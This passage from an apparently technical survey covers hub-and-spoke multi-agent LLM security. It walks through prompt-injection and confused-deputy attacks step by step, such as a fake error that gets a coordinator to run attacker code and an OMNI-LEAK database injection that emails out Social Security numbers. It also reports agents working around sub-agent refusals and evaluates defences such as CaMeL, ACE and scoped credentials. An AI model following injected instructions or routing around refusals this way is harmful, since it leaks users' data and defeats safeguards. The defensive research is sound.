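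Better models reduce the 20% injection rate. With GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, the chance of losing all ten tools falls to about 0.1%. That figure assumes one try per malicious tool. With 100 independent tries each, the chance goes back up to about 9%.

### Taking over a coordinator with a false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, carried out confused-deputy attacks on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In most of the set-ups they tested, a coordinating model assigns work to sub-agents that read files, browse the web, or write and run code. The simplest attack goes as follows:

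1. The user asks to see the contents of a file, perhaps a saved email attachment.
2. The coordinator gives the job to the file agent.
3. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the file is protected and will open only if someone runs it as a Python program. Below the message is a program that gives the attacker a command line on the user's computer.
4. The file agent reports the error to the coordinator.
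5. The coordinator tells the code agent to run the file.

The file agent can only read, and it accurately reports what it reads. The attack works because the coordinator treats a progress report as reliable even though the attacker wrote it.

When the attack started from a malicious web page, its average success rate across models was 45–64%, depending on the framework and coordinator. This range is approximate because the averages for AutoGen are lower than the paper's per-model figures imply. Conventional prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58–90% of the web attacks.

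Refusals by single agents didn't always help. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code agent then executed it. In a CrewAI run, the coordinator decided that running the file might be unsafe, practised a supposedly safe way of reading files on a dummy, and then used that method to run the attacker's program. Coordinators are meant to find another way when a step fails, and these coordinators treated refusals as failed steps.

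One AutoGen set-up had no central coordinator and let the agents take turns in a fixed order, yet it was about as vulnerable to the attack as the others. The underlying weakness is that agents act on one another's reports without checking them. A hub has the same weakness and more authority for an attacker to misuse.

All the models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones resist injection much better. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case with GPT-5.6 Sol as the coordinator. Over three sessions, a user added a harmless rule to the agent's memory file, expanded it to skip permission checks for system folders, and then asked to see the file where Linux stores encrypted passwords. The coordinator had a second sub-agent verify the edits, which checked only their wording and placement, not what the new rule would allow. The coordinator didn't open the password file, so the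 poor check did no further harm in this run.

### Leaking data past a working access control

A hub can also defeat an access control that works as designed. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when a privileged user was logged in. The attacker wasn't privileged and could only write to the public table.

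1. The attacker enters instructions as the name of a department in the public table.
2. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent reads the instructions and fetches all the Social Security numbers, which this user's login allows.
4. Its reply to the coordinator contains the numbers and an instruction to send them to the attacker's address.
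5. The coordinator tells the email agent to send them.

The database agent can't send email and has no information about the email agent. Naik and colleagues describe withholding this information as a safeguard that limits what a compromised sub-agent can do, and IsolateGPT hides its tools from one another for a similar reason. The safeguard didn't stop this attack, because the coordinator had that information and could use the email agent.

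Each model went through 3,000 runs with ten attacks. The table gives the average number of runs per successful leak, with ranges across three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knew how the database was organised | Attacker didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
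| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Naik and colleagues calculate that even at the lowest of these leak rates, one per 500 queries, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days if each person makes about one relevant query per day.

Further tests combined the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the weakest, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini as the sub-agents, the data leaked once in every 6 to 16 runs. GPT-4.1 mini had rephrased the attacker's instructions, which removed the signs that might have alerted the coordinator. With the roles reversed, the data leaked once in 84 runs at worst, and never in four of the six settings. So a hub whose model resists attacks well when reading them directly may still fail if a weaker model reads them first.

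Adding a coordinator made leaks more likely with one model but not with another. In a variant where the attacker wanted the private data copied to the public table, GPT-4.1 complied about once in 170–250 runs when it worked alone and once in 42–63 with a coordinator. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly safer with a coordinator.

### A faulty worker or a faulty coordinator

Experiments on the layout of agent systems seem to contradict each other, partly because they put the fault in different places. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each system produce errors. Systems with an agent in charge lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% for groups of equals and 23.7% for chains. The faulty agent was always a worker, such as a debater or a problem solver, and never the judge or critic above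 it, so these results are evidence for hubs only in the case of a faulty worker.

The judge could also compare several agents' answers to the same question, which a hub often cannot do. In the example assistant, only the drive tool can fetch the annual report, so the hub has nothing to compare it with. Coordinators may not compare answers even when they can. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examined records of agents at work and classed 53.1% of them as showing a coordinator that accepted one result without checking it. That category seems broad, because one of its examples is a coordinator that planned four searches and then answered from its own knowledge without doing any of them.

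Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a false but plausible notice about a change of data source and measured how many agents came to rely on the notice. They varied the position of the agent that received it (*From Spark to Fire*).

| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The hub usually stopped a worker's error but spread its own errors to all the other agents. A well-disguised error could still get past the hub. When Xie and colleagues presented the false claim as company policy or an urgent security patch, LangGraph's final result was wrong in at least 98% of runs, compared with 32–52% for CrewAI.

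*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with six newer models. One agent in a group of six argued for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. As the hub, it got 65% of the agents that had started with the right answer to change it. The figure was 33% when all the agents could talk to each other, and 24% when the agent was a worker in a star.

Their explanation uses a model of how people form opinions, in which the group's final view is a weighted average of its members' starting views. If the hub never changes its mind, its share of that average is

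r = 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

where N is the number of agents and ψ, between 0 and 1, is how far each worker gives way to others. For a hub with ten workers and ψ = 0.5, the share is 55%. If every agent pays equal attention to each of its neighbours, a stubborn agent has a 17% share in a fully connected group of eleven and 12% as a worker in a star. As the group grows, both of these shares shrink towards zero, but the hub's share only falls towards ψ. Adding honest tools therefore dilutes the influence of a bad worker much more than that of a bad hub.

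These experiments measured persuasion, so they probably understate what a hijacked hub could do in a tool-using agent. An email tool sends any message specified in a valid call, so the hub doesn't need to persuade it.

A hub is also a weak point when the faults are in the messages between agents rather than in the agents themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 29,000 runs with such faults. Chains and hierarchies completed about 3% of their tasks, while groups of equal agents completed 53% because the correct information could arrive by another route.

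### Star, chain and mesh

Agents can work without a hub by passing work along a chain or talking to each other directly in a mesh. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) compared these layouts with a hub-and-spoke star in three environments. In these tests, the user was the attacker and asked GPT-4o-based systems to do something harmful. The table shows how often each system completed the harmful task.

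| Layout | Web browsing | Writing code | Using a desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the worst layout for browsing but the best of the three multi-agent layouts for the other two kinds of work. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how much of the task each agent sees. In the browsing star, the hub split a harmful request into single clicks and form entries, and each specialist saw only its harmless-looking piece. In the mesh, every agent saw the whole request and could refuse it. In the coding chain, each agent received the previous one's output, which looked like an ordinary specification.

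A hub with one worker completed 5% of the harmful browsing tasks, half as many as a single agent, so a hub can help if it considers the whole request before delegating. The model mattered more than the layout in some tests. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks in any layout, and none of the coding ones.

Hagag and colleagues didn't test prompt injection or a hijacked agent, so their results don't show which layout would best contain a compromise. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer. It tests attacks that work only if the right piece of a prompt reaches an agent the attacker already controls. Star layouts were often vulnerable even when the attacker hadn't optimised the attack, while chains were less vulnerable because the piece might never reach that agent. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments, a false claim spread through both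 mesh frameworks within three steps. Removing the hub eliminates a single point of failure, but also the point where someone could stop the spread.

### Attacks on orchestration software

In all these experiments the attacker works through a model, but attackers have also exploited flaws in the software that hosts agents. People use Flowise to build agents by connecting blocks on a screen, and its server then runs those agents. The US government's vulnerability entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), describes a flaw in the block that connects an agent to an MCP server. The block took the connection settings as text and ran any JavaScript in them while parsing. This flaw is separate from the one in Flowise's list of allowed programs, though both involve the same kind of setting.

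According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), the attacker's code ran with all the privileges of the Flowise server, so it could read files and start other programs. The entry lists the maximum severity score of 10. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6.

Sources disagree about whether an attacker needed credentials. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* says that no login was necessary, and the severity score is based on the same assumption. Corgea's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* says that the attacker needed an API token, a key that lets a program use the server.

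An attacker who ran code on such a server could reach its agents' workflows, any conversations it stored, and every model key or tool password that the server program could read. Such an attack belongs in the second row of the table of takeovers and, like CoreBreak, bypasses the model. The demonstration that Corgea reproduces only created a file on the server. SonicWall reports that attackers have exploited the flaw, but its report does not establish what they took.

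### The case for a hub

Linking ten tools directly to each other takes up to 45 connections, each of which needs its own checks. Linking them through a hub takes ten, and the operator can check every message, keep one log and stop everything at once from the hub.

Zou and colleagues make a similar argument for central mediation. Today's agents get their identity checks, input filters, memory stores and policy engines from separate packages, which label the origin of data in incompatible ways. An attacker who gets around one package can often undermine assumptions that the others rely on. A single layer that every message must pass through could apply the same labels and rules everywhere.

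Some evidence suggests that a central check works. Xie and colleagues added a program to the message path that split each message into separate claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and sent contradictions back for correction. It kept false claims out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In one mode, the program reserves resource-intensive fact-checking for agents that summarise or make decisions, because their mistakes spread furthest.

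*BlindGuard* (2025), a system that detects and cuts off compromised agents, stopped an attack even though it misidentified the source. A hijacked worker in a star network had already misled the hub. BlindGuard missed the worker and blocked the hub instead, which kept the attack from spreading because the workers could reach each other only through the hub. Blocking the hub also stops the agent system from doing anything useful, but this may be acceptable during an attack.

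These advantages disappear if the attacker controls the code that provides them. An attacker who has only steered the model can't alter a log that ordinary code writes, but one who has taken over the hub's program can delete the log and make the hub ignore the stop button. The log and the stop button should therefore be kept outside the hub's process, preferably on another machine.

A gateway separate from the planner and made of ordinary code, like IsolateGPT's hub operator, could inspect, record and block every call. But if the gateway also held every tool's credentials, a flaw in its code would still expose them all.

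## Taking the language model out of the trusted base

A hub's planner does the most harm when it reads hostile text and then chooses another tool call. Several designs prevent this by having the planner write the whole plan from the user's request before the agent opens any file, email or web page. Ordinary code then carries out the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls such agents plan-then-execute. A model may still read untrusted content to do one step, but a runtime monitor allows only the planned calls.

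To email John the annual report, the plan might be to find the file, look up his address and send one email. An instruction hidden in the report can't add a second email, because no component that reads the report can change the plan.

### The dual-LLM pattern

An early version came from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a software developer's proposal for an assistant with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes material between them. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

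1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`.

The privileged model refers to variables by name and never reads their contents, much as PerMIT's protected model uses handles. Willison allowed one exception, for answers the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

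Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the model return a different address, and the assistant will send the document there while following its plan exactly. Fixing the plan in advance protects the choice of actions (the control flow) but not the values that pass between them (the data flow).

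### CaMeL's interpreter

DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps the privileged and quarantined models and adds a check on the values. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. For example, a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder becomes three steps: fetch the email, ask the quarantined model for the address, and send the reminder.

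The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from which, so it treats Bob's address as untrusted if it came from an untrusted email. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this as a Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their capabilities and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy could allow emails only to known addresses and otherwise ask the user.

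Writing and maintaining these policies is a burden, as DeepMind's researchers acknowledge. A policy that often asks for confirmation would also add little protection, given how readily Claude Code users approve requests.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, later tested it on that benchmark with five models. At most 0.54% of attacks succeeded, but with no attack present, agents using CaMeL completed only 32–52% of the tasks, compared with 67–90% for undefended agents. The drop in task completion was smallest with Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised in programming. This fits CaMeL's design, which requires the planner to write a working program without seeing any of the data. Zhang and Lu are promoting a competing defence, so CaMeL's own developers might have achieved better results with it.

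### When CaMeL agents work under a hub

DeepMind designed CaMeL for a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when a hub directs several agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2 with no extra policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an attacker had put an instruction in the database.

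The first two agents stored the attacker's text in a variable that their planners never read, so their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator pasted the summary containing that text into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treats its instruction as coming from its user, so its planner read the attacker's text as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

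Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 0.0% with the new protocol. The benchmark's attacks therefore seldom exploited the gap, but an attacker who knows about it could target it. Agents completed fewer tasks under the new protocol, though the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models.

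### ACE plans without knowing which apps exist

CaMeL's planner still reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can influence the plan. Li and colleagues, who had hijacked IsolateGPT's planner this way, blocked this attack in their own design, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases).

In the abstract phase, a model reads only the user's request and invents the apps it would need. Each abstract app has a name, a short description, and types for its inputs and output, but no code. For the annual report, these might be a file finder, a contact lookup and an email sender. A model then writes the plan as a Python program that calls these apps. ACE restricts the language to keep the program easy to analyse. For example, a loop can't contain a command to break out early.

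In the concrete phase, ACE looks for installed apps that can do these jobs. A similarity filter removes unrelated apps. A model then compares each remaining app with the abstract app, one pair at a time, and writes code to translate between their inputs and outputs. Quick Ride's description could still make false claims about Quick Ride, but it can't make the model leave out Metro Hail, because the description isn't in the model's input when it judges Metro Hail.

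If several apps fit, ACE prefers the plan that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. It does this only when one plan's privileges are a strict subset of the other's. If two email apps both need only the network, ACE picks one at random.

### Keeping bank details out of an email

Before running the plan, ACE uses information flow control to check where data could go. The user labels the request and the data sources by sensitivity, and each app has a clearance. The labels can be sets of categories such as "financial", "medical" and "personal". If L(x) is the label on a value x and C(f) is the clearance of app f, then f may receive the values x₁ to xₙ only if

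L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ) ⊆ C(f)

ACE labels the app's output C(f), because the output might contain anything the app is cleared to handle.

In Li and colleagues' example, a plan loads the user's bank details and passes them to an email app. The bank app has the clearance {financial}, so its output gets that label. The email app's clearance is {personal}, which doesn't include "financial", so ACE rejects this combination before either app runs. If no other installed apps satisfy the rule, ACE stops with an error message. The check only compares sets, so no model has to judge whether the email looks suspicious.

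The check also finds less obvious leaks. A loop might send the contents of a variable over the network and then load the bank details into that variable, so the details leak only on the second pass. ACE catches this by updating the labels around the loop until they stop changing. A program can also reveal a secret without copying it, for instance by writing "0" if the secret begins with 0 and "1" if it doesn't. ACE therefore adds a condition's label to everything that depends on the condition.

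This only partly protects the annual report. The check can keep the report away from apps that aren't cleared for company files, but the email app needs that clearance to send it. Once the email app is cleared, the rule allows it to send the report to a stranger as well as to John.

### ACE's results and newer figures

Li and colleagues ran ACE on the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, and it never invoked an attacker's app with any of the models they used. ACE's planning models don't read app output, which stays typed data, so the injected text couldn't influence them. The result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements that design.

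ACE handled the user's own request correctly in 75.2% of cases with its best pair of models, GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for matching. When one model did both jobs, the rate was 67.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 66.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 47.2% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Most of the failures came from matching. When a user wrote "Find my future flight", ACE invented an app that searches for flights to book. The installed app searched existing reservations, so the matching model rejected it. A planner that had seen the installed app's description would probably have interpreted the request correctly. A more detailed request might have helped, but users would then have to anticipate how the planner would interpret it.

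Even 75.2% is a generous estimate of usefulness, because a case counted as a success if the right app ran without an error, and each request centred on one user app. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested a related design on the longer tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-5.4 nano, a newer but small model. Their planner can work with descriptions of the installed tools or, as in ACE, without them.

| Planner sees tool descriptions | Flow check | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
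|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Yes | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| No | Off | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| No | On | 6.7% | 0.0% |

When the planner couldn't see the descriptions, about three quarters of runs ended because SPA found no installed tool to match one the planner had invented. These scores suggest that the 75.2% doesn't carry over to tasks with several steps, although they aren't ACE's own scores and a stronger model might do much better. The attacks in this test came through tool output, so the table shows how much hiding the descriptions lowers performance but not how well it protects against a poisoned description.

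The flow check rejects many runs because SPA tracks how trustworthy data is as well as how secret it is. Data may reach a tool only if the tool is cleared for data that secret and the data is at least as trustworthy as the tool requires. Suppose an emailed invoice contains an attacker's account number, and the user asks the agent to pay it. The plan is correct, but the rule blocks the payment because an untrusted source supplied the account number. It would also block payment of a genuine invoice for the same reason. With descriptions visible and the check on, about 53% of runs ended in a rejection of this general kind. Girrens and Wang regard the trade-off as inherent in strict rules, but suggest labelling individual fields or raising a value's trust after an explicit check.

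SPA also lets later requests use earlier results without showing those results to the planner. The planner gets only a description of each stored item, which an earlier planner wrote before the data arrived. In tests with several requests in a row and the flow check off, hiding the stored data from the planner lowered SPA's task completion rate only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%.

### What ACE still trusts

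| Part of ACE | A failure that could expose the annual report |
|---|---|
| Abstract planner's model | Writes the wrong recipient into the plan |
| Matching model | Accepts a malicious app as the email sender, or writes translation code that changes the address |
| User's data labels | Leave the report unmarked, so the flow check lets any app have it |
| App clearances | Let an app receive files it doesn't need |
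| Flow checker and orchestrator | Approve a forbidden flow, or deliver the file to the wrong app |
| Containers and the host | Let one app read another's data |
| Chosen drive and email apps | Keep a copy of the report |

Li and colleagues describe the abstract planner as the most privileged and trusted component. It is in the TCB, but emails and app descriptions written by an attacker can't reach it, so the attacker can't easily make it fail. The matching model is more exposed because it reads descriptions written by third parties. SPA runs the equivalent translation code in a restricted interpreter, which limits what the code can access but might not stop it from altering an address.

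Language models therefore remain partly in the trusted base, but a model that reads emails, files or web pages can no longer choose the agent's next action.

### When the plan has to change

The main objection to fixed plans is that many tasks can't be planned in advance. A coding agent has to read an error message before it can choose which file to open. In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, the user asks the agent to transfer the money in an account to Alice but leave enough for the electricity bill. The agent has to open the electricity company's website, fill in whatever form it finds, download the bill, and confirm the transfer with a one-time code. A planner that has never seen the website can't list the form's fields.

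A fixed plan can contain branches and loops, so data can determine which of the foreseen paths the agent takes, but it can't add one that the planner didn't foresee. Some designers openly accept this limit. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who constrain agents to stop them from "solving arbitrary tasks".

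AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 shopping, daily-life and programming tasks, tests this weakness because its websites and files often contain instructions the agent needs. The table gives the share of tasks that Zhang and Lu's agents completed without an attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | DRIFT | ATrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 0% | 18.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 30.0% | 63.3% |
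| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.0% | 0% | 11.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 18.3% | 0% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 20.0% | 73.3% |

CaMeL's zeros fit the objection, although zero with all five models may partly reflect how Zhang and Lu set it up.

One response is to let the plan change under supervision. DRIFT predicts which tools the task will need, then judges the agent's actions against the user's request and the tools it has already used. It completed some tasks that CaMeL couldn't, but with four of the five models it completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. In the electricity task, it followed an injected instruction and entered the user's bank password on a fake website.

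FIDES, another design, lets the planner read tool output, but then lowers the trust label on everything in the planner's context and blocks calls that require more trust. Girrens and Wang reject replanning entirely. They argue that if SPA returned its checker's objections to the planner, the planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

ATrust, which Zhang and Lu published in November 2026, lets the set of trusted information grow during the task. At first, it contains only the user's request. After each tool call, a small language model splits the result into pieces and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task, taking account of what it has already admitted. If E_t is the trusted set after step t, and ΔE_t is a condensed version of the related pieces, then

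E₀ = the user's request

E_t = E_{t−1} with ΔE_t appended

The planner uses E_t to choose the next call. E_t excludes advertising, just as it should exclude an attacker's instruction. In the electricity task, ATrust kept the billing form and the bill, left out the fake request, and transferred the correct $1,653.10. A filter called PIGuard removed the whole web page, so its agent guessed the amount of the bill and transferred too much.

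On AgentDyn, between 0.4% and 4.5% of attacks got past ATrust, depending on the model. But ATrust puts a language model that reads the attacker's text back into the TCB. When Zhang and Lu added a sentence to each injection claiming that the sources were trusted and useful, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini as the agent rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. They also assume that the tools are honest, whereas ACE is designed for malicious ones. ATrust makes attacks less likely to succeed but, unlike a fixed plan, can't rule them out.

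### A gate instead of a fixed plan

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* gives a theoretical reason for ATrust's weakness. If a system distinguishes commands from data only by their content, an attacker who writes the content can forge a command. The system needs labels that come from outside the text and that the text can't change.

The paper's own design, Trinity, lets the planner read untrusted material and revise its plan, but not carry out actions. The planner proposes an action from a fixed list. A function written in ordinary code, σ(action, parameters, context), returns "allow" or "deny", and a separate worker carries out the allowed actions. One sample policy blocks opening confidential data right after untrusted input unless the user confirms. If a PDF contains an instruction to email the user's private login key, the planner may propose the email,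 but σ denies it.

Trinity can handle tasks that ACE can't plan, but it also gives an attacker more options, because a hijacked planner can propose any action the policy permits. Suppose the policy lets the assistant send company reports to anyone in the finance department. A hidden line in the annual report could then cause the assistant to send the report to one of John's colleagues there instead, and the gate would allow it. ACE's planner would never read that line. The Trinity paper acknowledges that the system doesn't prevent harm through authorised actions.

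It also sets targets for Trinity, including fewer than 5% false blocks and less than a 10% fall in task success, but gives no measurements. SPA lost almost half of its completed tasks when Girrens and Wang turned on a strict flow check, so the task-success target looks ambitious.

### Use in products

Widely used agents show little sign of these designs. The dual-LLM pattern forbids the shared context that Pirch and colleagues found in four open-source agents, and Claude Code shows its users plans but isn't bound by them. Archestra, a company that makes software for agents, has a web page about the dual-LLM pattern, which is evidence of commercial interest but not of how many customers use it. Coding agents may be slow to adopt fixed plans because much of their work depends on what they find in the code. An assistant that mostly sends files and pays known suppliers has more predictable tasks,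 so fixed plans would limit it less.

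## Limiting what a compromised hub can do

Fixed plans keep hostile text away from the planner, but they don't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the hub's code or copies its credentials. It is safer to assume that the hub will sometimes be compromised, and to give it less than the combined authority of all its tools.

### Credentials for one task

One remedy is to give the hub a new, short-lived credential for each task, covering only the actions and files the task needs. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this with five small language models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each scenario, a tool's result contained hostile instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded the call the model chose after reading them, then sent the same call to the service with different credentials. Reusing the call kept changes in the model's choice from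 affecting the comparison.

Depending on the model, 8.9–37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action with a broad credential, and none did with task-scoped credentials. The models themselves were no safer. They chose an action outside the task 2,054 times, and the broad credential let 1,649 of those calls through. The task-scoped credentials never blocked a call that the task allowed.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the task's permissions, and the credentials block those actions. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions for each task by hand, whereas a real product would have to work them out from the user's request.

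Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to automate that step. The study used 600 task descriptions from a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Limiting each department to the permissions its work might ever require removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure, compared with granting all 15. Adding a small language model that chose permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%, although this figure counts wrongly withheld permissions as an improvement. The model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, above the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use.

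That model also becomes part of the TCB. Noyan concedes that the model will grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the task description. A compromised hub could write such a description itself, so the software that issues credentials should get the request directly from the user.

Ordinary permissions are also coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify a recipient. A compromised hub could use it to send the report to a stranger. An attacker who stays in the hub also gets the credentials for each new task as they arrive, but doesn't get access to every tool at once.

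### Credentials outside the hub and checks inside the tools

A hub can use credentials without holding them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that originally kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its environment for an attacker to steal the tokens and start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the login tokens for external tools to a vault. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy fetches the token and makes the call, so the coordinating program never handles the token. Anthropic doesn't want to rely on narrow credentials alone, because that means guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with limited access.

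A compromised hub, like the proxy in *Tracekit Box*, can still use the credentials while the session lasts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which tests a commercial vault, also places the remaining risk in areas such as least privilege and the authorisation of individual actions.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's server can check the token and then apply its own policy to each call, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. A mail service could refuse to send attachments outside the company unless the user confirms on their phone, and a compromised hub couldn't switch that rule off. But the token has to identify the user. If a company's hub logs in to the drive with one account for all employees, the drive can't check whether the person asking may read the annual report.

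Sub-agents can have narrower credentials than the hub. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no built-in way to narrow authority when one agent passes work to another. They wrote a broker, a program between the agents and the tools, which gives each sub-agent a short-lived token for its part of the task. The token works only for the program that received it. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all of them when the agents shared one broad token. The hub still needs enough authority to cover everything it delegates.

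### The Agentic Principal Chain

The Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a design by Muruaga, adds limits that apply to the top agent as well. The chain starts with the user, p₀, followed by the orchestrator, p₁, which is the hub, and then the sub-agents. A gateway made of ordinary code keeps a signed record of each agent's scope and checks every tool call against it. A scope S has four parts:

- R, the resources the agent may use, such as a folder
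- A, the types of action it may take, such as reading or sending
- D, the classes of data it may handle, such as confidential
- X, the combinations of actions that APC forbids within one session

When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and it is bound by every ban in either. Each session also has a budget that limits things such as irreversible actions, computation and total potential damage. What agents higher in the chain use counts against the budget of those below them.

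The bans are meant to stop leaks that combine two actions, each permitted on its own. If X contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send external email", an agent that has done one can't do the other in the same session. An attacker might get around a banned pair by adding a step, such as copying the data to another file first, so Muruaga also allows bans on longer sequences.

A ban on a pair of actions sometimes blocks a task the user wants done. If John works for a client, for example, emailing him the annual report requires reading confidential data and then sending external mail. APC can lift the ban before the session starts if the user declares an intent that requires both actions. A hijacked hub might then send the report to a stranger, because APC mainly checks the type of action, not the details of the call. The operator could prevent this only by making John's address the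 one permitted destination.

### Why authority cannot grow down the chain

Muruaga defines an agent's maximum blast radius as the set of resources that are in its scope and that its remaining budget can cover:

BR_max(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p_i) − β_consumed(p_i)}

Here blast(r) is a damage score from 0 to 1 for resource r, β_max is the agent's damage ceiling, and β_consumed is the amount already spent. The theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is:

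BR_max(p_i) ⊆ BR_max(p_{i−1})

The proof is the same for every delegation. The new agent's resources come from an intersection, so they are a subset of the previous agent's. Its budget ceiling can't be higher, and it inherits everything already spent, so it can't have more budget left. A smaller budget can only remove resources from the set it covers. Neither set in the definition can gain members, so their overlap can't either.

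This limits the damage from a compromised sub-agent but leaves the orchestrator with the widest bound of any agent in the chain. The sub-agents' needs can push that bound up. In Muruaga's example scores, a shared team document scores 0.40 and sending external email 0.78, and by default each agent gets 70% of the previous agent's ceiling. Suppose the hub reads the document and a sub-agent then emails it. If each use adds its score to the total, the sub-agent needs a ceiling of at least 1.18, so the hub needs about 1.69, which would be enough for a compromised hub to send two external emails.

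The theorem doesn't guarantee any narrowing either, since every agent could have the same scope and ceiling. The bans restrain a hijacked hub more, because the gateway applies them to the whole session, whichever agent acts. A suitable ban could have stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack, in which one agent read the Social Security numbers and another emailed them.

### Testing APC with a fully compromised model

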